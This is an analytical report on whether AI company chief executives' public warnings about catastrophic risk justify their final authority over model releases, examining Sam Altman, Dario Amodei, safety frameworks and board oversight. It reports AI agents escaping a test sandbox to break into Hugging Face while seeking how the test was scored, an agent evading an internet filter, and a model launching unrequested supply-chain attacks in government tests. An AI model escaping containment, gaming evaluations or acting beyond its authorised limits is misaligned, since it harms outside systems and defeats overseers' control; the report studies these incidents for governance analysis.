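# Whether a chief executive's stated belief in AI catastrophic risk makes final authority safer

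## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Several people who run leading AI companies say publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe. In most of these companies, the same person has the final or nearly final say on whether to train or release a dangerous model. The claim is that a leader's stated belief in catastrophic risk is a reason to trust him with that decision, because if somebody must hold that power, it is better held by someone who fears what AI can do. Catastrophic risk means the chance that AI causes mass death, lasting loss of human control or harm on a comparable scale. A stated belief is what a leader says publicly about that risk, which may differ from what he thinks privately.

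This report uses five leaders as cases. Sam Altman heads OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Demis Hassabis runs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the Grok models. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has said much less about catastrophe than the other four, so he serves as a comparison.

In the same week of September 2026, leaders of AI companies warned about the technology and continued to compete. After Amodei called for the industry to slow down, Altman agreed and Musk posted "Dario is right", as NDTV reported. None of them proposed to stop. Altman wrote that pacing AI development did not mean halting it, though "it should be slower than it otherwise could be" (ABC7, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026). Anthropic was meanwhile preparing for a possible stock-market listing. In *AI leaders are warning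 the race is dangerous*, Umoh (2026) observed that the limits Amodei proposed depended on the whole industry acting together, and that a warning must eventually lead a company to decide what it will do differently.

### Who makes the decision

Final authority is the power to decide, after all advice, whether a company trains a model, uses it internally or releases it. Companies assign this power in their safety frameworks, which are published policies that set out the safeguards required for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the chief executive, or someone he designates, makes "all final decisions", including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, but OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and can decide without them. The board may reverse a decision. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is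 rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company was rewriting this framework in August 2026, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, still used it to classify the company's newest model. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer jointly make "the ultimate determination". They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The board and trust must also give their approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that a model adds little to the danger from other companies' models. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without naming a person or committee, so an outsider cannot tell whether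 Hassabis, the chief executive, has final authority. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the governance section "thin".

### The case for trusting a worried leader

In its strongest form, the claim is that a leader who thinks the risk is real would look for it, paying for tests that try to bring out the worst in a model and distrusting reassuring results. He would fund safety work before any customer asked for it, and he would listen to employees who brought bad news because it would fit what he already expected. He would also accept losses of revenue or market lead that a sceptic would refuse, since the sceptic would see no benefit in them.

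Simple arithmetic shows how much can hang on the belief alone. Suppose two leaders both think a catastrophe would be a thousand times as bad as a given release would be good. Each should then hold the model back if he puts the chance of catastrophe above one in a thousand. A leader who puts it at one in a hundred holds back, and a leader who puts it at one in ten thousand releases. They have the same values and the same model in front of them. (The numbers are invented.)

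The belief matters more because measurements don't fully settle how dangerous a model is. In February 2026, explaining why its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling the threshold out now took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Google DeepMind also concedes that its risk assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. When the tests are ambiguous, the expectations of the person who decides influence the decision, and someone who expects danger will treat an odd result as a warning when another person would dismiss it as noise. This is a good argument, and cynicism about the leaders' motives does not refute it.

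### Four links

Four steps connect a chief executive's public statement about catastrophic AI risk to a safer outcome. The statement has to reflect a belief, the belief has to shape the leader's judgement of a particular model, the leader has to act on that judgement despite pressure, and the resulting decision has to improve the outcome. If, for illustration, each step had an 80% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had, all four would succeed about 41% of the time. If a step fails, the outcome may still be safe, but the stated belief will not have made it safer.

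A chief executive's statement about AI risk may not show what he believes now. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", a line quoted in NDTV's survey of what AI leaders have said. He wrote it months before he co-founded OpenAI, when he had no AI product to advertise, which is some evidence that he meant it. But his belief may have faded in the eleven years since, and a statement like this doesn't specify what the speaker fears. Someone who says "AI is dangerous" may mean that it is dangerous in anybody's hands or in his competitors' hands, and he would have reason to act very differently depending on which he believed.

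A chief executive who sincerely believes that AI could be catastrophic may not apply that belief to a particular model. Many people know that driving can kill, yet consider themselves safe drivers. Similarly, a chief executive may be sure that some future system could escape human control and equally sure that the one his staff finished last week could not. Motivated reasoning, the habit of weighing evidence to support the conclusion one wants, usually without noticing, can lead him to approve every model while keeping his general belief intact. AI developers' safety frameworks leave room for such reasoning. Anthropic now asks for strong arguments that a system is safe, instead of the fixed safety levels around which it built earlier versions of its policy, and acknowledges that developers may differ greatly in what they consider a good risk assessment.

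Under pressure from rivals, investors and staff, a leader may then come to see his worry about catastrophe as a reason to build. He compares the risk if his company builds the system with the risk if it leaves the field to others. If he puts the first at 20% and the second at 22%, because he thinks the others are less careful, he will build a technology that he himself gives a one-in-five chance of causing catastrophe. All three companies have written some form of this comparison into their frameworks. Anthropic no longer commits to keeping the risk from its own models at an acceptable level regardless of what others do, arguing that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided that it says so publicly,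 judges that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stays more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind treats weak protections on comparable public models as a sign that its own release would add little risk.

The comparison may be correct, but it depends on the difference between two guesses, and a difference of two percentage points is far smaller than the error in either guess. It also gives each company a reason to cite its rivals as justification. So even a sincere belief in high risk does not by itself predict restraint, and an observer also needs to know what the leader believes about his rivals.

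Even a careful decision may not change what happens, because another company can release the same capability a month later, or a safeguard can fail. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing, and Meta reported a similar case in early August, according to ABC7. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic warn of catastrophe, while Meta's does not. Three incidents prove very little, especially since the public knows only about those that companies disclose, but they show that dangerous events can begin in a test, well before anyone asks the chief executive to decide on a release.

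### What trust depends on

Research on organisations helps identify which part of trustworthiness a stated belief can bear on. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. This fits the public's position towards whoever holds final authority over a powerful model, except that the public was never asked whether it was willing. Mayer and his colleagues traced trustworthiness to ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence in a particular field, and it may not carry over to others. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is keeping to principles that the person who trusts finds acceptable, and people judge it partly by whether someone's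 actions match their words.

A belief that AI could kill a great many people is not itself any of the three. It has some bearing on ability, since nobody manages a danger well without recognising it, but recognising a danger is a small part of managing it. A leader can be very frightened of AI and still misjudge test results or believe the wrong advisers.

A chief executive's belief in AI catastrophic risk is weaker evidence of benevolence than it seems. A catastrophe would kill the chief executive too, so even a completely selfish person could fear one. So could someone willing to gamble with other people's lives for a prize they think is worth it.

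Statements matter most for judging a leader's integrity, though indirectly. A leader who warns of catastrophic risk sets a standard for judging the decisions that outsiders can check: releases, delays, pauses, changed commitments, and published safety reports. The warning is not evidence of integrity until someone compares it with those decisions.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses little by making it, whether or not it is true. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk can inform a listener whose interests are close to the speaker's, but informs less as their interests diverge. A costly signal is an act that someone without the professed belief would be unlikely to take. An expensive act is a signal only if it is a greater burden for someone pretending to hold the belief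 than for someone who holds it.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the difference. Of 100 heads of AI companies, 30 would give up a major competitive advantage for safety and 70 would not. Of the 30, 90% issue public warnings. So do 60% of the 70, because warnings also bring attention and influence (some critics call them marketing). Separately, half of the 30 perform some act that requires a sacrifice, but only 10% of the 70 do. An observer who knows these proportions, but not which kind a particular leader is, should reason as follows.

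| What the observer learns | Among the 30 who would give up the advantage | Among the 70 who would not | Chance that this leader is one of the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| He warns | 27 | 42 | 39% |
| He does not warn | 3 | 28 | 10% |
| He performs the costly act | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| He does not perform it | 15 | 63 | 19% |

The last column is the number in the second column divided by the sum of the second and third, which for a warning is 27 out of 69. A warning moves the estimate from 30% to about 39%, while the costly act moves it to about 68%. The size of the change depends on how much more often leaders who care do each thing than leaders who don't, which is one and a half times as often for the warning and five times for the act. On these numbers, silence changes the estimate more than a warning does, because nearly every leader who cares speaks up. If warning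 became so customary that both kinds of leader did it equally often, a warning would not change the estimate.

The best-known real warning is a one-sentence statement published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco. It reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, but Musk and Zuckerberg did not. Signing carried some risk, since a chief executive who links his own product to extinction invites attention from regulators, but the statement did not commit anyone to do or refrain from anything. The list of signatories also does not separate the executives who were worried from those who were not. Musk had backed a call that same year for a six-month halt to AI development, as NDTV notes, which was a more specific demand than anything in the statement.

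Real acts are harder to classify than the one in the table. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 and acknowledged a competitive disadvantage, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. But the pause followed a series of security incidents, and TechCrunch linked the two, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A leader with no fear of extinction might also pause after such incidents, if only on legal advice. If 40% of unconcerned leaders would have done the same, instead of 10%, the pause raises the estimate to 35%, which is less than the warning did. Anthropic, by contrast, said that its six-week delay in starting to train new frontier models was unrelated to any incident, according to InfoCom. If so, the delay is a better kind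 of signal than OpenAI's pause, though six weeks is a modest sacrifice.

When a leader gives up some control by granting others binding power to stop or remove him, the act has value apart from what it reveals about his beliefs, because that power still constrains him if the beliefs fade or were never there. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its trust the power to request outside review of the company's risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers, so the trustees can have someone else examine the reasoning behind a release. Under the same policy, the company needs the trustees' consent to the release itself only when its argument relies on the risks that its rivals already pose.

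## Sam Altman at OpenAI

At a Bloomberg conference in San Francisco in June 2023, an interviewer asked Sam Altman why the world should trust him. He replied that it shouldn't, and that "No one person should be trusted here," according to Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman*. He added that he held no shares with extra votes and that it was important that the board could fire him. If the board could in fact do so, Altman had accepted a binding limit on his power, which is worth more than any statement about risk. He also thought the board should eventually be "democratised to include all of humanity", as Analytics India Magazine recalled that November, just after the board fired him.

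Earlier the same month he had explained why OpenAI would not list its shares on a stock market. *Sam Altman says OpenAI won’t go public now* (Shin, 2023) reports that he expected to make decisions about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, that "public market investors would view very strangely". A leader who fears catastrophe has good reason to want freedom from such investors, because they might revolt if he shelved a profitable model. But that freedom protects reckless decisions as well as cautious ones, and it left OpenAI's board, which ran a non-profit organisation and had no shareholders to answer to, as the main check on him. The freedom may be temporary, since The Business Times described OpenAI in August 2026 as heading for a listing.

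### The board fires him

The board removed Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023. It said that a review had found him "not consistently candid in his communications" with the directors and that it no longer had confidence in him (Fortune, 2023). He returned as chief executive five days later.

Altman described the days after his dismissal in a March 2024 interview, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*. On Friday he thought the decision was bad but treated it as final, and began planning a small research project. That evening OpenAI's executives told him they would fight it. On Saturday two directors called to ask whether he would come back, and he set conditions. On Sunday the board appointed a new interim chief executive instead. According to Pringle (2024), in *Sam Altman admits being pushed out of OpenAI was ‘wild’*, more than 700 employees signed a letter threatening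 to resign and follow Altman, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, hired him and offered to match the pay of anyone who joined him. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had taken part in the dismissal, but he signed the letter and said publicly that he regretted his role.

The board had the legal right to replace Altman, but it could not make his dismissal last because it had no means of running the company if nearly everyone left. Altman said in January 2024 that resigning would have destroyed the employees' shares, which for many of them were most of their wealth, and he took their letter threatening to resign as proof of their commitment to OpenAI's mission. He may be right, but Microsoft had offered them jobs, and their shares were also in danger if Altman stayed away and the company fell apart, so an employee who cared only about money could have signed too. The letter shows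 that Altman had overwhelming support, but it is poor evidence on whether the directors' complaint was justified, since most signers had no way of knowing what he had told the board.

His return also changed who would oversee him. Altman told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he felt he could not work with the old board unless its membership changed. One director, Adam D'Angelo, stayed. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined at the suggestion of the outgoing directors, while Altman had suggested Bret Taylor, a technology executive, before that weekend. Altman was therefore negotiating over who would have the power to dismiss him, just after the board had dismissed him for lack of candour.

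Altman's account of what the episode proved changed within two months. Pringle reported that he said at Davos in January, "The board did have all of the power there." In March he conceded that the board's legal power to fire him "didn't quite work" in practice. He called this a governance failure and admitted that it was now harder for him to look someone in the eye and say that the board can just fire him. The March version fits the facts much better. He also deserves credit for it, because it weakened an assurance that had made him look trustworthy.

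Altman has been fairly generous about the directors' motives. In March 2024 he described them as "well-meaning people on the whole" who had made poor decisions under pressure, and in *Reflections*, an essay of January 2025, he called the affair a governance failure by well-meaning people, himself included. He mainly criticized the structure, saying that a non-profit board answers only to itself and that he would prefer one that answered to the whole world. This is a reasonable objection to the old board, but the employees and investors who reversed its decision do not represent the whole world either. If the directors were as sincere as Altman says, then conscientious overseers concluded that he should go and were unable to make him leave.

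A non-profit board still controls OpenAI. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, saw little chance of another dramatic dismissal and wrote that the new directors were putting more pressure on the company to deliver returns to investors. OpenAI's safety framework allows the board to overrule Altman on a single model, which might be easier than dismissing him because hundreds of employees would be unlikely to resign over one delayed release. But the directors would first have to know that something was wrong with the model, and they depend on management for much of that information.

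### Honesty towards the board

In April 2026 the New Yorker published a 16,000-word investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which they discussed in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). They wrote in the article's title that Altman may control our future and asked whether he can be trusted. They drew on more than 100 interviews and about seventy pages of Slack messages and personnel documents that Sutskever had compiled for the board, according to Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire*. Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, had also kept notes, and in his view "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself".

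Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes Farrow and Marantz, who called the collected memos "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Some directors took the memos as proof that Altman, who had been entrusted with humanity's future, could not be trusted. Karen Hao had reported similar doubts in The Atlantic in 2025. According to Fortune's (2025) summary of her account, Sutskever said he did not think Altman was "the guy who should have the finger on the button for AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, told staff in 2023 that she was not comfortable with Altman leading the company to AGI.

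This evidence calls for some caution. Amodei, Sutskever and Murati all later founded companies that compete with OpenAI. Sutskever assembled his documents to persuade the board, so he presumably left out messages that showed Altman in a better light. He also changed sides within days of the dismissal, and Murati's name came first on the letter calling for Altman's return. But Sutskever wrote his memos while he was still OpenAI's chief scientist, so commercial rivalry is an unlikely motive for them. Messages saved at the time are also better evidence than memories collected years later, and three senior colleagues who worked closely with Altman reached much the same conclusion.

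The most relevant allegation came from Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman. She said in a 2024 interview on The TED AI Show that he had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, and that the directors therefore could not tell how well those processes were working. OpenAI's new board gave a different account in March 2024, after the law firm WilmerHale had reviewed the dismissal. The firm found a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board but concluded that worries about product safety had not caused the decision, and that his conduct had not made his removal necessary. Both accounts may be true, since the old directors may have been unable to rely on what Altman told them about safety even if they had no particular dangerous product in mind.

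Altman replied to the New Yorker in April 2026 with a personal post about his critics, his own record and an attack on his house. Someone had thrown a Molotov cocktail at the house during the night of 10 April, and he published the post the next day. The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* reports that he admitted past mistakes. Kotova's *The ring of power pushes insanity* treats the post as his response to former colleagues who had accused him of lying. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it*, Altman wrote that the contest over AI has "a real 'ring of power' dynamic" and makes people do crazy things. The ring in Tolkien's novels corrupts almost anyone who keeps it, including people who want to use it for good. If Altman's comparison is right, it applies to him too, and it supports what he said in 2023 about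 not trusting any one person. But it is about what power does to people in general, so it cannot settle whether he told his directors the truth.

A leader may believe in catastrophic risk without being honest with overseers, and vice versa. In the March 2024 interview, Altman called Sutskever "a credit to humanity" for how much he thinks and worries about getting AI right. By Altman's account, then, Sutskever was unusually worried about AI, yet he still did not want Altman to hold the final decision, for reasons other than how much Altman himself worried.

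Some invented numbers show how much a chief executive's candour with his board can matter. Suppose that one chief executive fears catastrophe and catches 80% of dangerous models himself, while another is less worried and catches 60%. A well-informed board catches 60% of the models that the chief executive misses, but a board from which he withholds information catches only 10%. Under the worried chief executive, 8% of dangerous models get through if he is candid and 18% if he isn't. Under the less worried one, 16% get through if he is candid. On these figures, the public is slightly safer with the less worried chief executive, if he is candid, than with a worried one who withholds information from his board.

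Fear of catastrophe may even tempt a leader to be less candid with his board. If he is convinced that the world is safer with his company in front, and that nervous directors could ruin it through a misunderstanding, he has what seems to him a good reason to control what they hear. A leader who didn't care about catastrophe would not have this temptation. Nobody has shown that Altman reasoned this way.

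### How his warnings changed

Altman's public position on regulation has changed considerably since 2023, then partly reversed. Testifying to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in May 2023, he proposed a new federal agency that would license the most capable AI models and could withdraw a licence. The following month, he told a Bloomberg conference that developers training models above some high capability threshold should face certification, external audits and safety tests. He said that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was not an existential threat, "but how sure are we that GPT-9 won't be?" He added that even a small chance of a very bad outcome deserved attention. He had also signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, though The New Atlantis described him as optimistic that researchers could learn to align AI with what people want.

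The day before his dismissal, Altman still argued that current technology did not need heavy regulation. But if a model could one day match the output of a whole company, then a country and then the world, he said, "maybe we do want some collective global supervision" (Fortune, 2023). In March 2024 he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that no company should be making these decisions and that governments needed to set the rules, even if people accused him of wanting regulation that would protect OpenAI from competitors.

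In May 2025 Altman testified to the Senate again, this time before the Commerce Committee at a hearing about winning the AI race. Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be for the United States to copy Europe with a heavy-handed system of prior government approval. Altman said it would be "disastrous". He asked for a single, light-touch federal framework. This is hard to reconcile with his 2023 support for licensing the most powerful models, which is a form of prior approval. By 2025 OpenAI's models were much closer to whatever threshold he had in mind, so his earlier argument should have led him to ask for more oversight. In the meantime, Washington had become hostile to regulation, and lawmakers were far more worried about China.

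A defender could answer that Altman never wanted heavy-handed rules and that Cruz's question was loaded. Altman has also consistently preferred national rules to a patchwork of state laws. But OpenAI has worked against particular bills. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* contrasted his warnings with the company's opposition to SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. It also criticised OpenAI's part in an Illinois bill, describing this as a company writing rules to limit its own accountability. The article granted that this was, to some extent, working within the democratic process, but said Altman's call for calm after the attack on his house rang hollow because he had spent a decade warning about AI.

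On 9 September 2026 OpenAI again asked for regulation, calling for mandatory national safety rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. The same week, a senator opened an investigation into OpenAI's security failures. OpenAI may have learned from those failures. It may also have seen that some regulation was coming and wanted to influence it. Altman's position in 2023, 2025 and 2026 was each time politically comfortable in Washington.

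In March 2024, Fridman asked Altman whether he feared losing control of AI. Altman replied, "That is not my top worry as I currently see things." He said he had worried about it more in the past and might do so again. When Fridman brought up an AI that escapes its confinement and connects to the internet, Altman called this a "theatrical risk". He was glad that somebody was working on that risk, but he thought very capable safety researchers had become fixated on it and had pushed other serious dangers out of the discussion.

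In July 2026, something similar to the risk Altman had called theatrical happened at OpenAI. During a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped their supposedly isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in its August report that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored. As far as is known, nobody was seriously harmed.

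In posts on 14 September 2026, Altman again wrote about loss of control, along with the danger of concentrated power. He had been paying more attention to concentrated power for some time. *Our principles*, published on OpenAI's website in April 2026, said that a good future was not guaranteed and that power could end up in few hands (Altman, 2026).

A leader whose warnings never changed would be a poor judge of evidence, so it matters what prompted Altman's to change. His concern about loss of control fell when models seemed easy to contain and rose after his own agents had escaped, a possibility he had allowed for in 2024. He seems to have responded to evidence, though rather late. His views on regulation did not follow the evidence in the same way. He was least willing to accept government approval in 2025, when models were more dangerous than in 2023 and opposing regulation was more politically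 rewarding.

### What OpenAI did in 2026

OpenAI made several decisions between August and October 2026 that delayed its work or reduced its sales, and it also released the most dangerous model it had ever rated.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What had happened before |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet stricter controls | The company could not rule out that the model was at its Critical level for hacking ability; agents had broken into Hugging Face in July |
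| 18 August (announced) | Paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August | The Hugging Face break-in |
| 3 September | Began to release Astra, with limits on its hacking abilities | OpenAI had placed the model at the Critical level two days earlier |
| By 25 September | Paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent had got round an internet filter on 20 September; other agents had probed US government websites |
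| 28 September (reported) | Shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests |

The restriction of 7 August was partly the result of planning. OpenAI's 2025 framework, written more than a year earlier, required the company to halt further development of a model with Critical hacking ability until it had specified safeguards strong enough for that level. But the restriction came less than three weeks after OpenAI had linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, and an outsider can't tell how strictly the company would have applied its framework without that embarrassment.

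The two-week pause was mainly a response to the incident. OpenAI announced it together with plans to rewrite its safety rules, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The September pause also followed incidents, though news agencies disagreed about which. The Press Trust of India traced it to the agent that got round a filter and consulted an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press tied it to the probing of government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. That condition is more demanding than a fixed number of weeks, but OpenAI itself decides when it is met. A Senate investigation was also under way by then, which gave the company another reason to pause.

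The release of Astra is harder to judge. It is the first model OpenAI has placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity, and the company began selling it two days after saying so. But the public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI said only a small group of testers would have the full capabilities, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Such tools can also help people defend computer systems, and withholding them might have left those systems more exposed to attackers with other models.

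These limits protect the public from customers who want to misuse Astra, but they do less to stop the model from exceeding its instructions when a user has asked for nothing harmful. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's hacking safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed an attack on targets outside its assignment, without being asked, by tampering with software that others would install. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs, The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The version on sale has its safeguards on, so the 29.2% figure doesn't describe what customers face, but it suggests that the model had this tendency before OpenAI released it.

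The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence in OpenAI's favour. According to Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company acted on its own test results before the model reached any customer. It gave up a planned release while it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors. A purely commercial company might have done the same, because businesses do not want to buy an agent that ignores its limits, and another public incident that month would have been very damaging. But a company determined to ship would have explained the results away, and OpenAI did not. The fault that stopped the release of GPT-6.1 was also close to the one the British testers had found in Astra, which was already on sale.

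It is hard to tell how much of this was Altman's doing, because OpenAI announced the pauses and the release as company decisions. Its framework gives the final decision to him or someone he designates, so he was responsible for them regardless of who argued for them internally. But the shelved model is weaker evidence about Altman's beliefs than about OpenAI's conduct, since he may have insisted on stopping it or given way to staff who insisted.

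Nathan Labenz, a podcast host who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, has defended the leaders of the main AI companies, arguing that they take the danger seriously and that worse people could easily have been in charge. The events of 2026 give this some support. A chief executive who thought talk of catastrophe was nonsense would have found it harder to explain a halt in training to his investors, and would probably have employed fewer people who wanted one. Labenz is comparing these leaders with others who might plausibly run such companies, and Altman may do fairly well by that standard.

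In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, Gary Marcus argued that the New Yorker's reporting confirmed his long-standing view that Altman should not be trusted. He also objects to letting one man decide whether to release a dangerous model. Marcus is not a neutral judge, since he persistently opposes OpenAI and accuses Altman of resorting to hype whenever he is in trouble. But his objection to one-man control would also apply to an honest chief executive who sincerely feared AI, because that executive could still be wrong, and someone else would need the knowledge and power to overrule him. Altman himself made much the same point in 2023.

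## Dario Amodei at Anthropic

Dario Amodei has been at least as frank as Altman about holding power that nobody gave him. In a television interview in November 2025, he said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and a few people were making the decisions about AI (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*). When the interviewer asked who had elected him and Altman, he answered, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Rogelberg, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*, 2026). Three months later, he said on a podcast that power in the industry had become concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident", and that chance had partly decided who led the companies (Angelo, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, 2026).

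Admissions like these are easy to make, but Amodei has concluded from them that governments should regulate companies like his, and has acted on that to some extent. In June 2025 he wrote in the New York Times against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, a month after Altman told the Senate that requiring prior government approval would be "disastrous". In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that campaigns for AI safety rules. The gift was about 1/19,000 of the company's $380 billion valuation that month, and Rogelberg notes that the group opposed others backed by OpenAI's investors, so the gift also helped Anthropic against a rival.

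When Anthropic publicised an AI-run cyberattack in November 2025, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the warning an attempt to have open-source models regulated out of existence. Amodei said in February that "warning about risks is not in our commercial interest". But in January he had told Fortune that "businesses value trust and reliability", and businesses supply about 80% of Anthropic's revenue. Both remarks can be true, since talk of catastrophe may put customers off while a reputation for care attracts them, but that reputation makes the warnings less of a sacrifice than he suggests.

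### What he fears

Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, compares advanced AI to a country of 50 million geniuses that suddenly appears in a datacentre. Such a country might turn on humanity, help terrorists kill millions of people, or allow a government or a company to seize power. Amodei rejects the argument that AI will inevitably turn on its makers, and thinks the odds are good if people act decisively. Someone who regards disaster as a real but avoidable danger can build AI without contradicting himself, which would be much harder for someone who thought disaster was likely whatever he did.

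Amodei put AI companies fourth among the groups he feared might use AI to seize power, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, and undemocratic countries with large datacentres. He found it "somewhat awkward" to include his own kind of business. He thought ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent fraud, was "unlikely to be up to the task". He suggested that companies might publicly promise, for example, not to stockpile military hardware or use their products for propaganda. Such promises guard against a company that wants to rule, but not against a well-meaning chief executive who misreads a test result. He came closer to that problem in a warning, covered by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), that money and power will tempt AI leaders to play down the risk, a temptation he faces as much as anyone.

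In January Amodei wanted only limited rules, starting with transparency, and said that much stronger measures would require better evidence of "imminent, concrete danger". By September he thought he had that evidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI was now speeding up the development of its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

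So Amodei changed his mind after the kind of event he had said would change it. This compares well with Altman, who was least willing to accept government approval when models had become more dangerous. Amodei still thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones.

Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first whether or not anyone followed. The other two would do it little commercial harm if everyone took part. Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the most advanced work by then, as Alberto observed in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, and a slowdown that applied to everybody would leave them in front. Amodei wrote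 that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If he is right, a leader who cared nothing about catastrophe could also support the plan. Hassabis, Altman and Musk all expressed support soon after Amodei published it.

### Who could overrule him

Anthropic's most important limit on its chief executive is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose some of the company's directors and can remove them. Anthropic's 2023 description of the arrangement planned for the trust to choose a majority of the board within a few years and let the trustees pick their own successors. But the trustees cannot veto a release in most cases, and they cannot dismiss Amodei themselves. If they lost confidence in him, they would have to persuade the directors to dismiss him or replace directors until they had a board that would.

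Anthropic's arrangement is no stronger on paper than OpenAI's in 2023, when a board that did not answer to shareholders could dismiss Altman directly. Critics point out that the directors the trust selects will face much the same incentives as the others, and may be unwilling to remove a chief executive if doing so would greatly reduce profits. Under the 2023 terms, a large enough majority of shareholders could also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic justified this by calling the trust an experiment that might need correcting. That is reasonable, since trustees can be wrong too, but it means that shareholders can ultimately overrule the trustees, who have no financial stake in the company.

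After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, was confident that the same thing could never happen at his company. This no doubt reassured customers and investors, but it is less reassuring to anyone who wants the chief executive to be removable. Nobody has tested Anthropic's governance by dismissing its chief executive, as OpenAI's directors did, and Anthropic's employees might well side with Amodei, as most of OpenAI's sided with Altman.

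Trustees and directors also need to know what is going on inside the company. Amodei admitted in September that, although Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line that Ball (2026) singled out in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Anthropic had already let outsiders examine some of this work. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that deals with AI automating AI research, then published an updated review, expecting Anthropic to revise the report. However, reviewing a finished document is a limited check. In a passage quoted by The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei said that evaluators inside the company can see "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether staff follow the practices they claim to follow.

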